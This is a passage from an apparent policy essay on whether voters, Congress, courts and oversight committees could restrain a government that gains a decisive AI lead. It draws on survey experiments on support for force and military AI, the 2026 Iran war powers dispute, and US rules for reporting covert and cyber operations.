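The dissertation also tested Russian opinion and found that using robots had no significant effect on public support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments changed people's answers the most. This is a reason not to assume that any safer weapon makes the public more willing to go to war. But the effect may have been too small for the survey to detect, and Russians may be careful about what they tell an interviewer about war. Public opinion also matters less in Russia because voters cannot readily remove the president.

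### Moral objections to an attack

Automation should weaken voters' moral objections less than their other objections, because attacking an innocent country is just as wrong when a machine does it. Experiments suggest that these moral objections are real but depend heavily on who the victims are.

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published the best-known test in 2013. They told about 760 British adults and about 1,270 Americans that a country was developing nuclear weapons, and asked whether their own government should attack its nuclear sites. They randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, along with its alliances, trade and military strength.

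| Respondents | Support for attacking a non-democracy | Support for attacking a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| British | 34% | 21% |
| American | 53% | 42% |

The answers to follow-up questions suggested why. People saw a democracy as less threatening and thought attacking one was more immoral. They did not expect the attack to be more expensive or more likely to fail. This is encouraging for democracies with weak AI industries, because cheaper and safer weapons would not remove either reason.

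It is much less encouraging in China's case. The scenario resembles an AI race, in that a rival is building a dangerous technology and the government could destroy it in time, and a small majority of Americans supported the attack when the rival was not a democracy. The finding about threats could mean either less or more support for an attack. Voters might see no need to attack a country that had fallen hopelessly behind, but a president could describe any progress it made as the beginning of a threat.

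In a 2017 survey, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American warship, killing about 2,400 people, and that the United States had invaded. Respondents chose between continuing the ground war, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on the Iranian city of Mashhad to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill two million. Support was higher, at about 67%, for a conventional bombing raid that would kill 100,000.

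Sauer and Schörnig, drawing on earlier research, had described the same order of priorities. Democracies try to spare foreign civilians as long as they are winning and their own soldiers are safe, but put their soldiers first when they have to choose between the two.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery were more optimistic after they repeated the conventional bombing question in a 2020 article. They added questions about ethics and the laws of war and found that Americans strongly believed it was wrong to target civilians. They concluded that a majority would probably oppose such a raid in reality, and that much depended on whether anyone raised law and ethics in the public debate. If they are right, politicians, judges or journalists have to bring out the public's moral opposition, and a secret operation would leave them no time to do so.

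An AI lead would change the choice that Sagan and Valentino offered. If machines did the fighting, there would be no 20,000 soldiers to save, so a president would lose the most persuasive excuse for killing 100,000 civilians. Voters might therefore insist on a more careful campaign. They might also be quicker to support starting one, since nobody they knew would have to fight in it. The experiments on drones and on civilian deaths are consistent with both reactions. Together, these reactions would lead to more frequent attacks with fewer deaths in each.

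Some forms of domination, such as an ultimatum backed by overwhelming power or a ban that kept a country permanently poor, would kill few people directly and produce no pictures of bombed cities. Voters who object to killing may not feel strongly about coercion, and none of these experiments measured attitudes toward it.

### What people think of military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on public opinion about the weapons themselves. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much autonomy the AI had.

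| | AI supports a decision | A human stays in control | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units |

People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones, and a system that kills without human intervention was the least popular everywhere. But its average rating was below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. (The midpoint of the 1 to 7 scale is 4, though Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 in one place.) Support was generally higher in China and Taiwan, where people also distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. The question about autonomous killing described a defensive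 system, and an offensive one would probably have been less popular.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the attitude that best predicted support across all six uses was a belief that AI benefits society. Each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness, a general readiness to use force. People who said that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were no less supportive overall, and their views clearly differed from other people's only on the system that kills on its own.

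People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point on the risk scale. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may fear AI because it is powerful and conclude that their own army needs it before a rival gets it. Alternatively, people who think AI is important may rate both its risks and its benefits highly. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations, but if the first is right, warnings about dangerous AI can increase support for an arms race.

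An earlier experiment supports the first explanation. Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They also became much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. Opposition to autonomous weapons thus weakens under the conditions that a government would cite to justify building them.

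A leader could avoid most of the remaining opposition by keeping a person formally in charge of each lethal decision. Jungherr and colleagues warn that this human control may mean little in practice, because an officer who has seconds to approve a machine's suggestion may not understand it. They mention the American air strikes on Iran in 2026, in which AI reportedly helped select an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. The routes to domination also rely heavily on the uses of AI that people mind least. An attacker who wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would need AI to search satellite images for missile launchers and to disrupt communications, and the public readily accepts both uses.

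People with more confidence that shared international rules keep the peace were slightly more favourable to military AI, so they were not an obvious source of resistance. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. These people may assume that their own government would use the weapons within the rules.

Nationality explained only about 5% of the variation in support, and the rest was between people in the same country. On this measure the Chinese and American publics do not hold opposite views, although Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their army. The two countries differ far more in how much their governments have to respond to public opinion.

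### How Americans see the race with China

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many are unwilling to give up safety for it. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China, surveyed more than 3,000 adults. About 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. When asked to choose, though, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and only 9% wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

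These answers are consistent if people regard leadership as desirable but not urgent. They also suggest that a president who asked voters to accept more dangerous AI to gain a larger lead would face real resistance. But the survey is more than a year old, and respondents were choosing between speed and safety at home. Someone who chose slower development may have been thinking of stolen data or unreliable products, and might be happy for the United States to dominate China if it could do so safely.

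Neither this poll nor the nine-country survey measured whether people would want their government to use an AI lead to make other countries obey. The question about nuclear sites comes closest, but it concerns a single attack on a country that might become dangerous. A better survey would describe an easy victory over a weaker country that posed no threat, with a lasting gain for the respondents, and would vary whether the victims died, lost their government or only became poorer. Until someone runs one, the claim that voters would tolerate domination is based on their attitudes to shorter, more limited uses of force.

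### Whether the costs would come back

An automated war may not remain free of casualties. In *Blood and Robots*, Gartzke expects opponents to attack civilians when they cannot reach soldiers. He argues that destroying machines puts little pressure to concede on a country that can build more of them. By sending machines, such a country also reveals that it wants to avoid casualties and may not care much about the dispute, so a few deaths among its own or its allies' citizens may be enough to make it give up. His example is Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Bill Clinton to withdraw.

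He also expects these wars to last longer, because the weaker side will avoid battles it is sure to lose and wait for the stronger side to tire. Even an overwhelming bombing campaign cannot force a government to agree to terms, as Saddam Hussein showed when he kept his troops in Kuwait through weeks of air attacks in 1991. A long war would give American voters time to notice what was happening and perhaps a chance to object in an election.

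If voters foresaw all this, they would have a selfish reason to oppose even a war fought by machines. But the deaths would come after the war had begun, and Gartzke himself expects governments with such weapons to start and widen conflicts with less debate at home. Attacks on civilians may also increase support for the war. After the attacks of September 2001, about nine in ten Americans supported military action in Afghanistan. Most of the victims in 2001 were civilians at home, unlike the soldiers who died on an optional mission in Somalia. Retaliation against civilians at home can lead voters to see a war of choice as self-defence.

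The argument also assumes that the weaker side can still strike back. China can, because it has nuclear weapons, and so can any group able to smuggle a bomb across a border. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage might prevent most retaliation, in which case only the people it had defeated would suffer.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, doubts that fear of casualties does much to prevent war. He writes that the United States could bomb small Caribbean countries such as the Bahamas, Barbados or Grenada into surrender with almost no losses, but that the economic, political and moral consequences are enough to deter it. Governments that ignore those consequences tend to ignore their own casualties too, as Russia has in Ukraine. Safer weapons would therefore do little to make either kind of government more likely to use force.

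Most Americans approved when the United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and overthrew its government, losing 19 soldiers. Wood is still right that powerful countries pass up nearly all the easy wars open to them. They may do so for moral reasons, or because small neighbours usually give a great power what it wants and leave it with little to fight about. If the second explanation is right, this restraint offers no protection against domination.

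Wood also thinks autonomous weapons could take the place of a war, because a government could send them instead of troops to help the victim of an invasion. NATO countries have armed Ukraine but have not fought for it, because a direct clash with Russia might escalate. Advanced autonomous weapons would let them do almost as much as an army could. Wood would also welcome some additional wars. He says the deaths in Somalia were why neither the United States nor the United Nations acted to stop the 1994 Rwandan genocide, in which at least 500,000 people died in about 100 days. Autonomous weapons might have made intervention politically possible.

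This is a serious argument against treating every restraint on force as good. Voters who refuse to risk their soldiers can prevent a rescue as well as a conquest, and a technology that removes the risk makes both easier. Whether it led to rescues or conquests would then depend on the government's motives and on how well outsiders could judge them. A leader who wanted to dominate a region could also follow Wood's advice by sending machines to a friendly government and letting it subdue its neighbours, without risking American soldiers or asking voters to support a war.

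## Whether a legislature can stop a war in time

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often started fighting first and argued about permission afterwards. Donald Trump did this on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces attacked Iran. By early December, both chambers of Congress had voted to end the war and his party had lost its majority in each, yet the war was still going on. Congress had far more time and public support than it could expect during a fast attack run by AI, so this war is a fairly generous test of its ability to stop one.

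### What American law requires

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies and pay for them, and forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Article II makes the president commander-in-chief. Lawyers agree that he may repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote, but they have long disputed what else he may do without one.

Congress tried to limit the president's power to wage war without its approval in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which it passed over President Richard Nixon's veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), the president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and must report to it within 48 hours of sending them. He must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it, extends the deadline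 by law or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the country. He can take another 30 days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

The War Powers Resolution lets the president go to war only when Congress has authorised it or when an attack on the United States or its forces has created an emergency. Some people misread its 60-day deadline as permission to fight anyone for that long. But a president who ignores the law's limits faces no automatic penalty, so in practice he has about two months before the deadline becomes an issue.

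The law does not define "hostilities". The House committee that reported the bill in 1973 wanted the word to cover confrontations in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of armed conflict. Government lawyers have since used a much narrower idea of war. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) describes their view that the president may use force without Congress's approval if it serves an important national interest and is limited in its "nature, scope, and duration". They generally reserve the word "war" for long and substantial fighting that puts American personnel at significant risk.

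Congress can order troops home by a concurrent resolution or a joint resolution. A concurrent resolution needs a majority in each chamber and doesn't go to the president. The president can veto a joint resolution, as he can any bill, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 relied on concurrent resolutions. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot impose legal duties without presenting a measure to the president. No court has applied this ruling to war powers, but most lawyers expect that one would.

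*Chadha* raised the vote needed to stop a war from a majority in each house to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If every member votes, that is 290 instead of 218 in the House and 67 instead of 51 in the Senate. The Constitution appears to require a president to win a majority in Congress before he starts a war, but if he starts one without asking, 34 senators can let him continue by voting to sustain his veto.

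Congress gave opponents of a war a way to force a vote without their leaders' consent. Under the 1973 timetable, a committee has 15 days to report a concurrent resolution and the chamber then has three days to vote. The other chamber then follows the same steps, so the process takes at most 36 days unless the chambers pass different versions or vote to change the timetable. In the Senate, any member can also force a vote on a joint resolution after ten days, and the filibuster, which normally lets 41 senators block a bill, does not apply. The House has no such shortcut for joint resolutions, so the Speaker can usually keep a binding measure off the floor.

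### The war with Iran

Trump reported the first strikes on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline. A ceasefire began in early April. The day before the deadline, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, argued that days under a ceasefire don't count toward it. On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", though more than 50,000 American troops were still in the region and the navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026). A blockade is an act of war under international law. Members of Congress had already left Washington for a week, after the Senate rejected a sixth attempt to end the war.

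Opposition grew as the war became less popular. On 19 May the Senate voted 50 to 47 to bring a binding joint resolution out of committee, with four Republicans in favour and three others absent. On 3 June the House passed a concurrent resolution by 215 to 208, after its leaders postponed a vote they expected to lose. The Senate approved it by 50 to 48 on 23 June. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* describes this as the first time such a measure had passed both chambers.

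Trump ignored the resolution. The White House called such resolutions unconstitutional and said the war had ended in April anyway. The next day Trump berated Republican senators at a private lunch, and the binding joint resolution then failed on a procedural vote. According to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026), the two Republicans who had changed sides said they wanted to leave room for negotiations. The United States and Iran had just signed an interim agreement, under which Washington lifted the blockade.

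Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz in early July, and American forces bombed Iran again on 7 July. Trump sent Congress a new report describing the strikes as "defensive" and "limited", and he reimposed the blockade. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026) treats this report as the start of a new 60-day period. If that is correct, a president could fight for years without a vote by declaring a pause every two months.

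The second deadline changed one vote in the Senate. On 24 September, Thom Tillis of North Carolina joined three other Republican senators in voting for the Iran war powers resolution. He said he did so because 60 days had passed since the July report. The resolution still failed by 49 to 50, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. The House had passed it by 214 to 208.

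Republicans then lost the midterm elections of 3 November. Democrats took nine Senate seats from them and will control both chambers from January. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 people, about six in ten voters said that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision, and WFTV reports that most of these voters backed the Democrat in their local House race. The poll does not show how many votes the war changed, since many of the war's critics would have voted for a Democrat anyway, and a president's party usually loses seats at midterms.

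When the Senate voted again on 19 November, opponents of the war lost by 48 to 51, slightly worse than before the election. Tillis went back to voting no, telling CBS News that the resolution was "just a statement from Congress" and that he had already made his own (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*). Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had voted in June to end the war, also voted no, as he had in September. Cassidy had lost his primary after Trump endorsed an opponent, and Tillis was retiring. Pressure from the president may explain many Republican votes, but it is a poor explanation for these two because neither man had another Republican primary to fear.

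| Date in 2026 | Days since the war began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 62 | The first 60-day deadline passes without a vote to authorise the war |
| 19 May | 80 | The Senate votes to bring a binding resolution out of committee |
| 23 June | 115 | Both chambers have passed a concurrent resolution |
| 7 July | 129 | American strikes resume |
| 24 September | 208 | The Senate rejects another resolution, 49 to 50 |
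| 3 November | 248 | Republicans lose the midterm elections |
| 19 November | 264 | The Senate rejects a further resolution, 48 to 51 |
| 3 December | 278 | Congress and the White House are still negotiating over money |

No vote in Congress had stopped the war by 3 December, and there is no clear sign that one delayed it. The fighting paused because the two governments agreed to pause, and it resumed two weeks after the June resolution. A seven-month lead in AI that began on the day of the first strikes would have ended in late September, five weeks before the election.

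Voters punished Trump's party severely. But Trump cannot run for a third term, and he kept fighting after the election. Selectorate theory has a gap for leaders who, like him, will leave office anyway. Susan Collins of Maine, one of the few Republicans who had been voting since April to end the war, also lost her seat. If voters punish a whole party, a legislator has less to gain by defying its leader.

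Thirteen American service members had died in the war with Iran by late June, a small number by the standards of earlier wars. Voters turned against the war anyway, largely because it raised petrol and diesel prices. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called their mood "an economic frustration". This suggests that a war with few American casualties won't necessarily go unnoticed. Disabling China's economy would probably raise prices in American shops by much more, so voters might well object to that too. They would have less reason to object to an automated attack on a small country that sells them little.

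### Withholding the money

Congress has a stronger position when the president needs it to pass something. A law ending a war requires his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. A law funding a war requires a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can usually block it. If the Democrats gained nine seats and lost none, they would have about 56 senators, which is 11 short of overriding a veto but more than enough to deny Trump funding.

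Federal funding was due to expire on 11 December, and Trump also wanted nearly $70 billion to replace weapons used in the war. Senator Tammy Duckworth and other Democrats proposed to supply some of this money in return for a limit on the war. A draft would have banned spending on the use of force against Iran until Congress authorised it (Rainey, *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*, 2026). It made exceptions for defence against Iranian attacks, air defence for allies, intelligence work and the evacuation of Americans. Duckworth told Jewish Insider that she was open to $48 billion, the Pentagon's estimate of what the war had cost (*Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds*, 2026).

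Republicans had repeatedly rejected resolutions, but they were willing to discuss this restriction. On 3 December Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee that drafts spending bills, said the two parties were "90% there" and waiting for the White House. He also called the restriction "a fiction", because the administration classed everything it did to Iran as defensive. According to Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems* (2026), he claimed that Democrats had dropped their demand to end funding for the blockade, though their official proposal still included it. If Kennedy is right on both points, Trump could sign the bill and continue much as before.

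Other people in the talks doubted that Congress could hold the president to a limit. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, said the president's constitutional power to defend the country made any restriction hard to enforce, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House spending committee, said he would not send Trump anything Trump would refuse to sign. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the same committee, opposed shutting down the government over Iran because a shutdown would not end the war. Troops stay on duty during a shutdown, though their pay may stop.

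Congress has stopped a bombing campaign by cutting off its funding. In June 1973 Nixon vetoed a ban on money for bombing Cambodia. Congress attached similar bans to bills he needed, and he accepted a cut-off date of 15 August, when the bombing ended. But by then American aircraft had been bombing Cambodia for more than four years, at first in secret. In a more modest example that Anderson gives from Trump's first term, majorities in both chambers opposed American involvement in the war in Yemen but could not override his veto. They later limited some of that involvement through annual defence bills, which he signed because he needed their other provisions.

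Congress can also give consent by accident. Under the War Powers Resolution, a spending bill does not authorise a war unless it says so explicitly. Yet when the bombing of Kosovo in 1999 ran past 60 days, government lawyers argued that Congress had authorised it by paying for it. A bill that paid, without any restriction, to replace the munitions used against Iran could support the same argument.

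Congress's control of money is a slow check on war because a president begins with weapons that Congress has already bought. The $70 billion was meant to refill stocks after nine months of fighting. A cyberattack would use up very little that Congress has to replace. If the victim repairs the flaw that was exploited, the attackers need computing power to find another, and private companies already pay for most computing power. A president would still need public money for large numbers of drones, and for the staff and machines to hold a conquered country.

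### Influence without a binding vote

Counting laws may understate Congress's influence. In *While Dangers Gather* (2007), William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found that after the Second World War, American presidents used major force less often, and responded to foreign crises more slowly, when the opposing party held more seats. Small operations did not follow this pattern. Presidents apparently expect hearings, hostile speeches and trouble over their budgets, and sometimes decide that a large operation is not worth it.

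In *After the Rubicon* (2010), Douglas Kriner found that major operations tended to be shorter when the president faced a stronger opposition in Congress. Hearings and critical votes attract news coverage and turn voters against a war, which makes it politically harder to continue. They can also encourage the enemy to hold out. One of his cases is Lebanon, where Congress had authorized Ronald Reagan to keep marines in Beirut for 18 months. After a bomb killed 241 American service members in October 1983, support in Congress collapsed, and Reagan withdrew the marines within a few months.

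The war with Iran partly fits both studies. Trump started it when his party controlled both chambers, as Howell and Pevehouse would predict. He signed the interim agreement two weeks after the House voted against the war, so pressure from Congress may have helped produce it. But fuel prices and the state of the fighting also gave him reasons to negotiate. The agreement also weakened the pressure from Congress, since it gave two Republican senators a reason to change sides. From January Trump will face a hostile majority in both chambers, which will be a much better test of Kriner's argument.

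Anderson thinks that even a resolution without the force of law has legal consequences. Presidents defend their power to use force partly by pointing out that Congress has let presidents use it for two centuries. A vote against a war is evidence that Congress no longer accepts this. The Supreme Court also often follows a 1952 opinion in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Judges usually refuse to hear disputes over war powers, but several courts have suggested that they might hear one if Congress and the president were in open conflict.

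Gregory Meeks, who sponsored the June resolution, said he would explore legal action to enforce it. Even if a judge agreed to hear such a case, the war might end before the court ruled.

Informal influence probably works best against the wars that take longest to prepare and fight. Legislators can hold hearings, and newspapers can report them, during the months a president spends moving troops. A president who can attack within hours has to worry only about how they will react afterwards, and few legislators may want to reopen the question if the attack has already made the country safer or richer.

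### Countries where parliament votes first

Some democracies require a vote before they send troops abroad. In Germany, a 1994 Constitutional Court ruling and a 2005 law require the government to get the Bundestag's approval for armed deployments. If the danger is too urgent to wait for a vote, the government may act first, but it must end the mission if the Bundestag then refuses approval.

These votes have occasionally changed the course of a war. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour of letting American troops invade Iraq from Turkey, but the motion failed because 19 members abstained and it needed a majority of everyone present. The United States had to invade without a northern front. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against joining air strikes on Syria, and David Cameron, the prime minister, accepted the result. Two days later Barack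 Obama announced that he would ask Congress to approve the American strikes, and he never carried them out. Holding a vote was only a convention in Britain, and in 2018 Theresa May ordered air strikes on Syria without one.

Researchers disagree about whether such votes make countries more peaceful. Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall found that European countries with stronger parliaments tended to do less in the 2003 Iraq war. In *Is There a Parliamentary Peace?* (2018), Wolfgang Wagner compared democracies across several interventions, from Kosovo in 1999 to the campaign against Islamic State, and found little evidence that a parliamentary veto generally kept countries out.

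One likely reason is that most governments in parliamentary systems control a majority. The Bundestag has never refused a government's request for a deployment. In 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the vote on sending troops against al-Qaeda to a vote of confidence in himself, so coalition members who opposed the mission risked bringing down their own government if they voted against it. He won by two votes. Ministers may also avoid proposing missions they expect to lose, in which case the veto restrains them without parliament using it. Wagner's comparison should capture at least some of this effect, because he looked at whether countries took part, not how their parliaments voted.

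The evidence comes mostly from countries deciding whether to join somebody else's war. Refusing was fairly easy because the United States would do most of the fighting anyway. A state with an AI lead would be deciding whether to start a war it expected to win alone. The democracies most able to start such a war have weaker rules on legislative approval. A French president, for example, must inform parliament within three days of an intervention but needs its approval only if the intervention lasts more than four months.

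### An attack that ends before the vote

A disarming strike with AI-designed weapons might last a few hours. The president would have to consult Congress beforehand only if he considered consultation possible, and he could argue that telling even a few legislators would have endangered the attack. His report to Congress would be due two days later. The Senate could not force a vote on a binding resolution until more than a week after the fighting had ended.

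The War Powers Resolution of 1973 also might not apply. It covers the introduction of "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities, and an attack by machines controlled from an American base might put no service member near the fighting. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that its bombing of Libya did not amount to hostilities. Patell and Guest show that a newer definition could have the same weakness. A 2014 bill to replace the resolution covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An automated attack that took an afternoon might not meet either condition.

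A lawyer could fairly reply that service members would still plan and order the attack, and that a strike on a nuclear power would put millions of Americans in danger. The House committee's 1973 definition would clearly cover such an attack, and the government's own test should too, as long as the target could hit back. But that test depends heavily on the risk to American personnel. A larger AI lead would reduce that risk, making it easier for a president to claim that he doesn't need Congress's permission.

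A president could also call the attack defensive, as Trump did in July. Both Iran resolutions that Congress considered in June made exceptions for defence, as any sensible law would. A president who believed that a rival's AI project was about to threaten the country could try to use such an exception to justify destroying the project. Patell and Guest add that he might claim to be defending an ally, which was part of the justification for the strikes on Iran in 2025.

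A first strike is the route to domination for which the Constitution most clearly requires a vote. The other routes require less or nothing.

| Route | Does American law require a vote first? | What a president could do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike | Yes, on the usual reading of Article I, unless he is repelling an attack | Give the order and report to Congress within 48 hours |
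| Threat or ultimatum | No | Make the threat and accept the rival's concessions informally. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate |
| Covert or cyber operation | No for covert action, and disputed for an open cyberattack | Approve it and notify a few members of Congress, sometimes afterwards |
| Economic outgrowth and denial of technology | No | Use existing export laws and leave the rest to private companies |

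A president might issue an ultimatum without moving any forces. If he sent ships or aircraft to support it, he might have to report to Congress, and the 60-day period under the War Powers Resolution might begin. A threat to use weapons already in place, or software that could reach the target from anywhere, would not start that period. The rival might also give in within days, long before the period ended.

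The blockade of Iran shows how easily economic pressure can become an act of war without a vote. The navy kept stopping ships while the president maintained that hostilities were over, and enforcing the blockade required no new law. Denying a rival chips requires even less force. The Commerce Department can tighten export controls under laws Congress passed years ago, and opponents would need a new law, probably passed by two-thirds of both chambers, to stop the department.

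As with the Teller Amendment, Congress would have the most leverage while the president still needed something from it, such as public money for military AI or new legal powers over the companies that build it. If the country could dominate by outgrowing other economies, the president might need neither, and legislators who suspected that domination was the aim might have nothing to vote against.

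## Whether courts and committees can check secret operations

Legislators and voters can object to a war only if they know about it. In *War and Democratic Constraint* (2015), the political scientists Matthew Baum and Philip Potter argue that elections alone do little to restrain a leader, because the leader nearly always knows more about foreign affairs than the public. Opposition politicians have to find out what the leader is doing and object publicly, and news media that reach most voters have to report their objections. Baum and Potter found that democracies with more political parties started fewer conflicts, but mainly where most people had access to the media. More parties means more politicians who could gain from exposing a bad policy. By that measure, the United States, with two main parties, has weaker protection than many European democracies.

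In *Four Trends That Could Put the Democratic Peace at Risk* (2016), Potter warned that new technology was shutting out both citizens and opposition politicians. Drones attract less attention than troops, and critics find it even harder to keep up when engagements are short and the enemy is unfamiliar. Potter added that well-meaning leaders also try to escape domestic constraints, because these limit how they can deal with problems abroad.

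The war with Iran drew attention because it lasted for months and raised fuel prices, but a short, secret operation might not affect prices and could go unnoticed.

### How democracies have used secrecy

Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), counted 70 American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, 64 of them covert. Statistics on wars therefore leave out most of these attempts. About four in ten of the covert ones succeeded. She argues that officials chose secrecy mainly because they expected it to save lives, money and the country's reputation.

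Some of those governments were democratic. In *Overt Peace, Covert War?* (2010), Alexander Downes and Mary Lauren Lilley studied American policy towards Chile. Salvador Allende, a Marxist, narrowly won the presidential election there in September 1970. Richard Nixon ordered the CIA to keep him from taking office and to hide the attempt from the State Department and the American ambassador. Chilean plotters, some of them in contact with the CIA, killed the head of the army, who opposed a coup. Allende still took office. The CIA spent about $8 million over the next three years to support his opponents, and in September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew him. A Senate inquiry later found no evidence that the United States took part directly in the coup.

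Downes and Lilley argue that the American operation against Allende contradicts the main explanations of the democratic peace. Allende's election did not stop American officials from acting against him, and secrecy meant they did not have to persuade voters. A defender of the theory could reasonably answer that Nixon hid the operation because he feared the public's reaction, and that this fear kept it small. When John Kennedy sent about 1,400 Cuban exiles to invade Cuba in 1961, he cut back their air support to conceal the American role, and they lost within three days.

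AI could make large-scale secret operations easier, because a few people with enough computing power might do damage that once required an army. A small group would also find it easier to keep the secret. If each person who knew about an operation had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a secret shared by 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of lasting the year, while one shared by 30 would have about a 74% chance. An attack that crippled a major country would soon be obvious, but by then it would be too late to prevent.

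### What a president must tell Congress

Newspaper reports in 1974 about Chile helped persuade Congress to pass the first law that required a president to approve covert actions personally and report them. The current version, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, covers attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must sign a written "finding" that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency he may decide first and write the finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. It must list the government bodies that will take a significant part but need not name private contractors, so legislators might not learn which company's AI model was involved.

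The House and Senate intelligence committees should normally receive the finding in writing before the operation starts. They can object, but the president does not need their consent. Objections sometimes work. In 2004 Nancy Pelosi, who led the House Democrats, reportedly protested so strongly against a secret plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election that the Bush administration cut it back.

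Congress can also refuse to fund secret operations. In the winter of 1975–76, after newspapers revealed that the CIA was arming fighters in Angola, Congress cut off the money. In 1984 it banned aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but Ronald Reagan's staff went on supplying them, partly with the profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

The Iranian sales also showed how long a president could delay his report to Congress. Reagan signed a finding for them in January 1986, and Congress learned of them in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the Senate committee and the head of the CIA reached an agreement in 1986, reportedly several months after Reagan signed the finding. The committee was to receive notice before an ongoing operation first supplied significant military equipment.

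The law still lets a president act before telling the intelligence committees. He must then inform them "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the law does not set a number of days. In "extraordinary circumstances" he may also show a finding only to the "Gang of Eight", who are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The other committee members are told that the finding exists and given a general description. Every 180 days the president must either show them the finding or send the eight leaders his reasons for continuing to withhold it, and there is no limit on how many times he can renew the restriction.

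Opposition leaders in the Gang of Eight may know about an operation without being able to do what Baum and Potter expect of them. In 2003, after a secret briefing on surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote a letter of concern to the vice-president by hand, because he could not discuss the programme with his staff or a lawyer. The public learned of the programme from *The New York Times* more than two years later. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read out parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But few legislators would risk disclosing an operation that might save or endanger American lives.

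### Cyber operations and hidden weapons

The duty to report covert actions covers cyber tools, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes, but the law exempts "traditional" military activities. A 2018 defence act counts secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional if they meet certain conditions, such as being part of a plan that the president or the defence secretary has approved in anticipation of hostilities, or aiming to deter or stop attacks on the country. A hidden attack by the armed forces on a Chinese data centre might therefore not require a presidential finding.

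The same act allows proportionate cyber operations against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if that country is waging a continuing campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. The defense secretary must tell the armed services committees about a sensitive cyber operation within 48 hours of carrying it out. Congress has had trouble overseeing even the rules for approving these operations. In 2018 Donald Trump changed them in a secret memorandum, which his administration kept from Congress for more than a year.

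| Operation | Who in Congress must learn of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action, normal rule | Both intelligence committees | Before it starts |
| Covert action, extraordinary circumstances | The Gang of Eight | Before it starts |
| Covert action without advance notice | Both intelligence committees | Afterwards, "in a timely fashion" |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Both armed services committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |

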